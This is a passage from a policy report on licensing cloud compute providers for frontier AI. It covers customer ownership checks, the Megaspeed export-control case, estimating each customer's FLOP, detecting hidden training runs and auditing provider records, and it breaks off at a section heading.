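FedRAMP is a bad fit for compute because it certifies particular services. A provider can get a small government cloud certified and leave out its biggest commercial clusters, where frontier models are much more likely to be. A license would have to cover every site that could contribute to a large training run. FedRAMP also lets companies choose their class according to what their customers will pay for, whereas a regulator worried about stolen model weights would have to make that choice itself.

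FedRAMP's warning about GCC High made some sense because the agencies reading it could decide whether to accept the risk to their own data. Most people whom a stolen model might harm can't protect themselves by reading a warning, so if a regulator could not tell whether a provider was secure, it would have to refuse the license or limit what the provider could host.

The biggest gap is that all of these schemes protect the data of the organization buying the service, but don't cover what the provider's other customers do with its machines. A provider could hold a Class D certification for its government service and, without breaking any of FedRAMP's rules, rent 30,000 chips in the next building to a developer whose owners it had never identified. The security standard would help protect that developer's model from thieves, but the government would know nothing about who was training it or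 why.

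## Checking who the customers are

A company that rents out computing power may know very little about a new customer. When the US government asked providers in 2021 what information they collected before opening an account, their lists had little in common beyond an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A payment method lets the provider bill the customer but doesn't show who would own a model trained on thousands of chips.

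### Two designs for the checks

US banks have to identify customers and their owners, investigate the riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim modeled their 2023 scheme for compute providers on these duties. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal used the same idea mainly against foreign hackers.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | January 2024 proposal |
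|---|---|---|
| Whom the provider checks | Any customer, American or foreign, whose computing approaches a FLOP threshold | Foreign customers of any size; it also collects details from Americans but need not verify them |
| What it collects | Company papers, names of directors, owners' birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers, and the purpose of the work | Name, address, means and source of payment, email, telephone number and internet addresses |
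| What it reports to the government | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Foreign customers' large training runs, and a yearly certification that includes how often it failed to verify someone |
| What records it keeps | Every grant or refusal of computing above the threshold | Evidence of identity, until two years after the account closes or was last used |

Egan and Heim's coverage suits a licensing scheme better because it includes Americans who rent at frontier scale. But the 2024 proposal is more specific about resellers and what to do when a check fails.

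Both count anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer, or has substantial control over it, as an owner. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer has an indirect stake of only 24%, so the provider would have to check whether that person controls the customer in some other way. The test also applies to individuals, and a large company with scattered shareholders may have nobody who holds 25%. The export rule of November 2026 depends instead on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A license should require providers to identify both the people who control the customer and its ultimate parent.

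### A check from start to finish

Suppose an American provider has a data center in Japan with 5,000 H100s and no customers from restricted countries. A reseller in Australia asks to rent 1,000 of the chips for 90 days on behalf of a Singapore company that is four months old.

The provider first identifies the customer. The reseller will sign the contract, so the provider has to ask who will use the chips. Egan and Heim's list for this step includes proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. The Singapore company has one director, share capital of about $10,000, and the same address as the firm that registered it.

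Next, the provider checks these details against Singapore's company register, because the customer could have forged its copies, and finds that everything matches. The 2024 proposal let providers choose what evidence to use, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It also required them to decide in advance when to refuse an account and whether a customer could use the service while a check continued. A customer asking for this many chips should get nothing until the check is complete, since the provider cannot take back computing it has already supplied.

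The provider then traces the owners, asking for a share register at each level. The Singapore company belongs to a holding company in Hong Kong, which belongs to a listed company headquartered in Shenzhen. The listed company's largest shareholder is its founder, who has 18%. A provider that looked only for people who own 25% or more would have found nobody, but the ultimate parent is clearly Chinese.

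The customer says it will train a model to spot defects in photographs of factory parts. The provider checks this against the size of the order and the customer's business. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, far more than such a model normally needs. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs $4.3 million, which is hundreds of times the customer's share capital, so somebody else must be paying. The customer's parent company in Shenzhen develops language models. None of this proves the customer is lying, but the provider should ask for a better explanation and ask where the money comes from.

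The provider also screens the customer, its director and each of its owners against government lists, mainly the US sanctions list and the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled American goods. It finds no match. Egan and Heim would also look for other signs of risk, including unclear funding, directors with links to a country of concern, large data transfers to or from such a country, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models require. Some of these signs are weak. For example, flagging directors who hold posts at Chinese universities would catch many ordinary academics, so such a post should prompt a question rather than a refusal.

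After deciding, the provider records what it asked for, what it received, how it settled any discrepancy, and who made the decision. It repeats the check if the customer changes owners, asks for more chips or uses them in a way that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Egan and Heim suggest alerts when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer crosses it.

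### What the provider must do under the November rule

The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, above the rule's limit of 12 million for companies with a parent in a restricted country. The provider must therefore get a license from BIS before it gives the customer access. Its contract is with an Australian reseller, but the rule also covers indirect access. Legal 500 advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signs the contract.

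The provider could instead refuse the order, or offer 700 chips, which come to 11.1 million TPP. The smaller order would need no license under the new threshold, but the provider would have to watch for other customers with the same parent company. If a second subsidiary rented another 100 chips, the combined total would reach 12.7 million TPP.

If a reseller will not identify its customer, the provider should refuse the order. BIS requires both data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers' ownership.

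Neither of the earlier designs would have handled this order properly. The order uses only about 15% of Egan and Heim's suggested starting threshold of roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and their first alert would come after nearly ten months. The 2024 proposal would have required the reseller to verify the Singapore company, but not to identify its ultimate parent. It would not have applied if the provider ran the Japanese data center through a foreign subsidiary. A scheme meant for both safety and export control probably needs a low threshold for checking ownership and a higher one for asking detailed questions about the work.

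### Shell companies

A shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business, costs very little to set up compared with what a smuggler can earn. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally, but one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026.

A shell company's papers may all be genuine, so the provider has to look for inconsistencies, such as a company with no staff, directors who serve dozens of unrelated companies, or bills that a stranger pays. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider cannot count on the register for American customers. Egan and Heim also suggest that government investigators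 make spot checks on customers, which is feasible because so few companies rent at this scale.

Many honest start-ups look suspicious by these standards. CoreWeave, for example, began as a cryptocurrency miner, changed its business, borrowed heavily and grew very fast. A provider that turned away every young, heavily indebted company would lose good customers and still miss a smuggler whose company is ten years old.

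### The Megaspeed investigation

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, broke export controls by helping to get restricted chips to China. Nobody had charged the company as of late November 2026, and it says it complies with all laws. Megaspeed bought its chips instead of renting them, but its supplier faced the same questions about Megaspeed's identity that a cloud provider faces about a customer.

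According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), the Singapore company Megaspeed dates from 2015 and took its present name in March 2023. Its only shareholder is another Singapore company, Swiftdata, formed in October 2023, and the same two people are listed as officers of both. Megaspeed's revenue went from zero to $294 million in a year, and its assets from $33 million to $3 billion. The Citizen's *Spies and silicon chips*, a report by the news agency AFP, says Megaspeed was the Singapore arm of a Chinese video game developer until a company linked to the businesswoman Alice Huang bought it. AFP's reporters found nobody at the offices of Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary.

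The register of directors was a poor guide to who ran the company. It lists Huang as a director only from March to November 2023, but she was chief executive during an inspection in June 2025, according to a joint statement with the Commerce Department published by the Department of Justice (2026). The Citizen reports that Singapore barred her from the country in February 2026 for giving inaccurate information to "downplay her role in Megaspeed". Megaspeed says she now has no position at the company, according to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*.

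Loans can reveal business connections that don't appear in share registers. In 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged assets to a Singapore company that corporate records link, through a parent company, to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. AFP thinks the pledge may mean that Alibaba helped Megaspeed grow. It does not prove that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed or used its chips, but a supplier that asked about loans would have had a reason to investigate further.

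Screening against the Entity List would not have flagged Megaspeed. The company was still not on the list on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), although the Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pressed for a listing for months. In MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell accuses Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings.

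Nvidia acted sooner. In May 2025 Commerce asked it for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The government has not said why. That October, Shilov reported in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China. By then Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Most of the warning signs were in public filings, but many appeared only after the buying had begun, so a single check in early 2023 would have missed them.

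### Resellers

A reseller may not know its customers well, and it may not want to share what it knows. The 2024 proposal treated American resellers as providers with their own duty to check customers. Foreign resellers would have needed an identification program that met the same standard. The American provider would have had to give the department a copy within ten days of a request, and would have had 30 days to end the relationship if there was evidence that a reseller was not carrying out its program. Thirty days is too slow for frontier AI, since a 90-day training run would be a third done by then.

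The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, pointed out that the provider that owns the machines often has no contact with the final customer. Resellers guard their customer lists because a provider could use them to win the customers for itself. A license could let a reseller send the names to the regulator instead, and tell the provider only that the customer has passed the check. The provider would still need to know which chips each customer was using so that it could cut off the right customer.

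A provider can sometimes spot a hidden customer without the reseller's help. It may see one user taking nearly all of the reseller's chips, or logins from a country where the reseller claims to have no customers, though users can disguise their location.

### Orders split among providers

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated data centers outside the United States. Each data center would supply 11.1 million TPP, within the November rule's limit, and the company would have a total of 2,800 chips and 44.3 million TPP. This may be legal, because the rule's threshold applies to each data center rather than to each customer. BIS could treat the sites as linked if they shared a workload, but the operators might not know that they did.

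Splitting an order makes a single large training run slower and harder to manage, so a customer that does it will probably ask for fast connections between the sites. Other signs of a split order include orders with the same start and end dates, or payments from one bank account on behalf of several companies, but no single provider can see all of these signs.

Antitrust law might not prevent providers from comparing customer lists, since Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause legal trouble. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Because the method only finds names that match, a customer that used a different shell company at each provider would escape detection unless the providers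 also compared ultimate parent companies. A regulator that received every provider's customer files could compare them more simply, but it would then hold a lot of commercially sensitive information.

### Checks that Nvidia imposes on its customers

In late 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told data center companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper had five sources, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. TechRadar adds that Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally during the summer and that it covers future contracts worldwide.

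Accounts differ on what the limit measures. TechRadar mentions 51% of revenue, while Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia would not sell to companies renting more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. A provider that rented 40% of its GPUs to Chinese customers at twice the normal price would pass the GPU test but fail the revenue test, because those customers would bring in 57% of its revenue.

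Neither version would keep a provider within the November rule. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's limit, but it would be supplying 77.5 million TPP, more than six times the rule's threshold. After BIS announced the rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly told neoclouds to stop serving Chinese firms if they wanted more chips, which is much stricter than the law requires.

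Nvidia also reportedly cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, companies must join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to remain official partners. Nvidia has reportedly set up a committee to oversee its export compliance.

A supplier can act faster than a government, and a provider that needs chips can hardly ignore it. But the provider may not know which condition it broke or have anywhere to appeal. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns that a supplier can cut a company off without government notice or a match on any screening list. An unwritten rule is also hard for outsiders to check, and Nvidia has an interest in continuing to sell. A license with published ownership checks would be fairer to providers and wouldn't depend on one company's sales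 staff.

### What banks' checks cost and find

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. The benefits are harder to measure. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). These institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Among those that tracked what happened to their reports, a median of 4% led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

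That figure probably understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. Pol (2020) was harsher, estimating in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what governments recover. His measure leaves out crimes that people never attempted because they expected a bank to ask questions, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

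Checks can also fail because the people who should make them don't bother. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In about 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive.

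A compute provider has an easier job than a bank in one respect, because at frontier scale it may have only a few dozen customers, and its staff can study each one. Banks search for a few criminals among millions of customers, so even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. The evidence from banks is more worrying when it comes to hidden ownership, since compute providers would face the same shell companies and have less experience with them. It also suggests that a regulator should send providers invented customers, as Findley and his colleagues did, to test whether they really make the checks.

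### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the 2024 proposal, partly on privacy grounds. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without identifying all of them, so the coalition expected that Americans would have to hand over personal details to start a blog or store family photographs online. A high threshold largely answers this objection, because these uses don't require thousands of H100s. Egan and Heim add that their checks don't require access to a customer's code or data. Providers would still hold owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which would attract thieves, so a license should require providers to delete them after a fixed period.

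The coalition also objected to the burden. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. Even $4,500 is only about 0.1% of the $4.3 million rental in the invented case. The delay is a more serious problem, since a 210-day review would last more than twice as long as the rental. Customers usually negotiate large orders in advance, which gives the provider some time, and the regulator could reduce the delay by listing which documents are sufficient. The coalition complained that the 2024 proposal had no such list and that, without one, the threat of fines of up to $250,000 per violation would push providers to collect too much information.

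It also argued that the checks would not work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in 2023 that identifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers. This is a strong objection to checks aimed at hackers, who can rent one server with a stolen identity and leave the next day. It applies less to a developer that needs thousands of chips for months and has to negotiate with a sales team. But nobody has tested customer checks on frontier AI developers, so supporters of the checks have no direct evidence either.

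Finally, the coalition warned that American companies would lose customers to foreign competitors. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and want it to agree on common checks with allies, starting with European countries and Japan. The November rule already gives Chinese-owned customers less reason to go abroad, because foreign data centers that use American chips must also ask about ownership. But a German company that objects to giving an American provider its owners' details can still rent elsewhere, and some companies probably will.

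## Measuring how much computing each customer uses

After identifying a customer, a provider still has to find out how much computing the customer uses and whether the customer is training a model. The provider can estimate the amount from its own business records, without reading the customer's code or data. Determining the type of work is harder, especially if the customer wants to hide it.

### From billing records to total FLOP

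Heim and colleagues call this measurement "compute accounting". In the simplest version, the provider takes the number of chips it assigned to the customer and the hours it billed, and assumes a utilization. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. At 40% utilization, the chips perform

4,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A customer's total computing use is an upper limit on what went into training any one model, because the customer may have split it among several models or used some of it to run finished ones.

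The regulator has to set the assumptions for these calculations in advance. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, the same calculation gives only about 38,000, so they presumably assumed a slower chip. Unless the regulator publishes a peak speed for each chip and number format, two providers could report very different totals for the same rental.

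Other records can narrow the estimate:

| Record | What it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned and hours billed | The most the customer could have done | Does not show how hard the chips worked |
| Network layout and traffic between servers | Whether the chips could share one job, and probably did | The customer can change the pattern, at some cost in speed |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere took part | Does not show what the data was |
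| Counters on each chip | Operations performed, sometimes by number format | Hard to collect if the customer controls all the software on the server |
| Power draw | Whether the chips were busy | The energy used per operation varies widely |

The counters come closest to a direct measurement, but chip makers designed them for debugging, so they do not resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The "GPU utilization" figure in Nvidia's software is the share of time the chip was doing something, so a chip working at 40% of its peak speed can show 100%.

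Power draw is a poor substitute for counters. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation and found a 25-fold difference between the most and least energy-intensive cases, mostly because of the number format. If an inspector had only a power meter, an operator could in the worst case hide extra work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The worst-case figure falls to about 6% if the inspector can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions.

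### Estimates that straddle a threshold

Providers may know utilization only roughly. If it lies between 30% and 50%, the 4,000 chips performed between 6.2 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The customer exceeded a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if utilization was above about 49%.

A rule should require a report whenever the top of the range crosses the threshold, and let the customer show from its own training logs that it stayed below. Telling every provider to assume 40% would be simpler, but a customer that reached 50% would go unreported, and the most skilled developers are the most likely to reach it. A fine or a cut-off should require the bottom of the range to be above the threshold, or equally strong evidence, because a mistaken cut-off interrupts the training run, while a mistaken report only creates some paperwork.

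At 50% utilization, the customer would reach 10^25 FLOP on the 59th day of its 60-day rental. A report at that point would be almost useless for stopping the run, so the provider should do the calculation when it signs the contract and repeat it if the customer adds chips or time.

### Telling training from other work

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work through the same step together, exchange results and start the next step. They do this steadily for weeks and send little data outside the cluster. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls with demand, and data flows constantly to and from users. A model answering a question makes one forward pass through its weights for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights.

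Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list which of its hardware setups could train a frontier model, which may be only a few. The provider would record known jobs on each setup and use the recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts jobs by type. Large customers would declare what they were doing, and the provider would compare each declaration with the classifier's result and ask about any mismatch.

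Early classifiers reached 95% accuracy on a public collection of readings from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the test jobs themselves, using more uniform software than real customers use. They also warned that a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer.

Accuracy has since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, taking nine standard readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 31 of every 1,000 recordings of other work. When they trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it still classified more than 99% of undisguised recordings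 correctly. This matters because providers keep buying new chips that the classifier may not have been trained on.

These readings come from the machine itself. A provider checking a customer can usually trust them, but a regulator checking a company's in-house computing cannot, because the company could forge them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signs of use in timing and memory delays, for cases where a regulator can trust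 neither the server nor the chip.

### Customers who disguise their work

A classifier learns to recognize AI training from patterns in example workloads. Many of those patterns, such as the timing of steps or the amount of memory in use, are not essential to training, so a customer who wants to hide it can change them. The provider may not recognize the disguised training until it has seen something similar.

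Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had already seen. Its detection rate was only 43% to 87% against the hardest unseen disguises, which they designed with knowledge of an earlier version's inner workings. Similarly, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of training under three unfamiliar disguises but only 48% to 88% under a fourth. Adding a separate test for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised that to at least 98%.

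A provider should therefore keep its classifier secret, since a customer with a copy could practice evading it. It should also look for steps a customer cannot avoid, such as the weight update. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected classification to be difficult against a well-resourced government. The 2026 results are more encouraging for ordinary commercial customers, but the experiments used at most eight chips at a time.

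Disguising training also costs money. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. At $2 per chip-hour, the 4,000-chip rental costs $11.5 million, and slowdowns of that size would raise the price to between about $16 million and $38 million. A government might pay that, though most companies would hesitate. The extra chip-hours would also appear in the billing records, however the work was disguised, so a rule should not exempt a very large customer from reporting just because a classifier labels its work as running a finished model.

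Even an accurate classifier can mislead a provider when a customer trains a model with reinforcement learning. If the provider examined only the chips running practice tasks, and not the ones updating the weights, it would reasonably conclude that the customer was serving a finished model.

### Comparing the work with a declaration

A provider can also record what the declared work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, which requires no examples of disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

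One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 4,000 chips behaved the same way, the provider would get about 450 alarms an hour. The provider would have to combine readings from many chips before asking the customer anything. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, and the work could be a scientific simulation or a new version of the customer's software.

The method depends on a reference recording that contains only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed the disguised training that was hardest to detect and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The provider or regulator should therefore supervise the recording and occasionally test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

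A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install. The power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that could follow this rhythm even when it drifted. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment with real training, the same disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

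All the power readings in that study came from a model because operators rarely publish real ones. Other repetitive work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also set off the detector. The detector could still help monitor in-house computing, since the inspector needs no access to the chips, but it should be tested on a real data center before a regulator relies on it.

### Customers who use several providers

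Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s from each of three providers for 60 days. The customer uses about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP at each provider if utilization is 40%, or 5.1 × 10^24 if it is 50%. If the reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP per customer, no provider has to report, although the customer's total is about 1.2 × 10^25 even at 40% utilization. Ansari rates providers' records as ready for regulators to use now, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own services and leave out chips that companies own themselves.

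The customer could also use the clusters in turn, moving a partly trained model from one to the next. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of each customer's cluster as well as its total use. A regulator could then notice a customer computing as fast as a frontier training run before the customer's total use at any one provider became large.

They also argue that the right threshold makes splitting impractical. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under it at each one. This assumes that only models far above the threshold matter, because a developer could stay under it with two providers for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

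A lower threshold for routine reports would help the regulator notice customers that split their computing among providers. If providers reported every customer that might have used 10^24 FLOP, a customer would need more than ten providers to pass 10^25 unnoticed. At 40% utilization, 10^24 FLOP is about 490 H100s for 60 days, so the reports would include many customers of no interest to the regulator. Each customer would need only one line, giving its ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, the chip-hours and the dates. Resellers' reports would also have to identify the cluster, or the regulator would count the same chips twice.

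The combined total would not prove that the customer had trained one model on all three clusters. The regulator would have to ask the customer, and could compare the answer with records of data moving between the sites.

The reports should go to the regulator rather than to competing providers. If providers could see how much each customer rents from their rivals, they could more easily divide up the market or keep prices high, which antitrust law tries to prevent. SpaceX, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic and also develops competing models. If providers shared their reports with each other, SpaceX would learn how much computing Anthropic buys from Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues propose a technical system for exchanging this information privately. For example, cryptographic methods can let companies add up secret figures and learn only whether the total exceeds a limit. As with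 customer lists, though, a customer could defeat this by using a different shell company at each provider.

### Keeping usage records confidential

Usage figures are sensitive even though they contain no code. A sudden jump may show that a developer has started training its next model, which competitors and investors would like to know. An outside audit of the reports exposes more information than the figures alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such audits as relatively invasive and only moderately effective.

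Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers, but someone who splits an order among several providers looks innocent to each of them. A sensible compromise would be for providers to send the regulator brief routine reports on large customers and keep the detailed readings themselves unless the regulator gives a specific reason to see them.

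Some of those readings could reveal much more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals. Their own sensor took 10 million measurements a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with one in every 256 of them. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs readings only once a second, so it is safer wherever the regulator can trust the machine. Providers should delete the raw readings after using them.

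Reports about companies contain little personal data, but login records identify individuals. The European Union's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, so an American rule that made providers report on European customers would probably face a challenge. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could share some of the information.

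### What usage records cannot show

A provider still cannot check a customer's training data, model design or safety tests without access to its code and data. Usage records also don't show whether the training produced anything, since Kimpson's monitor reacted the same way to a run that threw away every update.

Confidential computing might fill some of these gaps. Chips such as the H100 can run a program in a protected area that hides the code and data from the machine's owner. The chip then uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program that ran. A developer could use this to prove to a regulator that a specific model got a given score on a specific safety test, without handing over the model.

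Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use. Methods for proving facts about training were less advanced than methods for proving the result of a test, and one proposed method for verifying training data required the developer to share some of it. Scher and Thiergart add that existing chips may not be secure enough against state-backed hackers. A signed statement about one job also does not show what the customer's other chips were doing.

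To cover the other chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a register of everything the chips did. An inspector re-runs some of the declared jobs, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. In the earlier example, 4,000 chips provide 5.76 million chip-hours in 60 days. If the customer can account for 5 million, the remaining 760,000 could perform at most 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both are below 10^25. But the inspector needs the customer's code and data to re-run the jobs, and must run them in a data center that both sides trust to keep the code and data secret. Rival governments would struggle to agree on one, though a regulator and a domestic developer probably could.

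## Auditing records, equipment and sites

A provider writes most of the records that prove it is keeping to its license. An auditor therefore has to compare them with things the provider doesn't control, such as the chip maker's sales records, the customers' payments and the machines themselves. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of checking exported AI chips that they think could be in use within about a year. Eight of them would also suit an audit of a licensed provider:

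| Method | Who does it | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of KYC files | Accredited auditors, with BIS reviewing the results | Medium | Not invasive | The company decides which customers to report |
| Audit of compute supplied to each customer | The provider compiles the figures; BIS or auditors receive them | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers can divide work among providers |
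| Tracing chips through shipping papers | Auditors, company staff or BIS | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| Site visit, with serial numbers checked | BIS or auditors | High | Invasive | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or auditors | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | Faked video |
| Video tour directed by the auditor | BIS or auditors | Medium | Relatively invasive | Faked video |
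| Recall of randomly chosen chips | BIS or auditors choose; the owner ships them | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location check by signal delay | Chip makers build it; exporters or chip owners run it | High | Not invasive | Does not work on chips in transit or storage |

A "high" rating means even a government-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated buyer could evade a method rated "medium", and a buyer with moderate resources could evade one rated "low". Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests.

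### Customer files

Suppose an auditor is examining a provider with 32,500 H100s at four sites and 40 large customers. The easiest place to start is the know-your-customer (KYC) files.

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, a company files a report on each large customer in a standard format. The report covers the customer's identity and owners, where and why it will use the chips, the results of screening against government lists, any warning signs and how the company resolved them, and an overall risk rating. Software at BIS compares the reports with licenses and shipping records and flags any large customer that has no report. BIS officers then read every report with a high risk rating.

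A provider that wants to hide a customer can leave it out of the records it gives the auditor. The auditor should therefore use the billing system and bank receipts to list every customer that rented more than the threshold, then ask for all 40 customer files, which are few enough to review without sampling. For each customer, the auditor can confirm that the provider finished its checks before giving access, and that the company paying the bills is the customer. The auditor should also get ownership documents directly from the company register instead of accepting the provider's copies.

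Some companies avoid awkward facts by not collecting them. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods. Such an instruction does not show up in a KYC file, so the auditor would have to read sales emails and talk to the staff.

Avellar and Grunewald rate know-your-customer (KYC) audits as not invasive, which seems to understate how invasive they are for a cloud provider. The files may contain the birth dates of the customer's owners and the customer's plans for its next model. The auditor should read them at the provider's offices and take away only notes.

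### Compute supplied to each customer

For this audit, the provider gathers its billing records and its logs of which chips it assigned to whom, and estimates each customer's total FLOP. It adds up all the jobs, compares the total with the chip-hours it billed, and reports the results twice a year.

The auditor can add a check that doesn't depend on any single customer's figures. In six months, 32,500 chips provide about 142.4 million chip-hours. Suppose invoices account for 120 million, the provider's own work for 10 million, and repairs and idle time for 5 million. That leaves 7.4 million unexplained. At 40% utilization, they could perform

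7.4 million × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

A gap of about 5% in the records could hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss it as a rounding error.

The auditor also needs to check the hours that the provider has explained. Customers' payments can confirm the invoices, and a site's electricity use gives some indication of whether chips were idle. In-house work is harder to check because nobody outside the company pays for it. The auditor needs the scheduling system's original logs for that work, preferably copied at random times during the year so that the provider can't alter them before the audit.

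### Matching serial numbers

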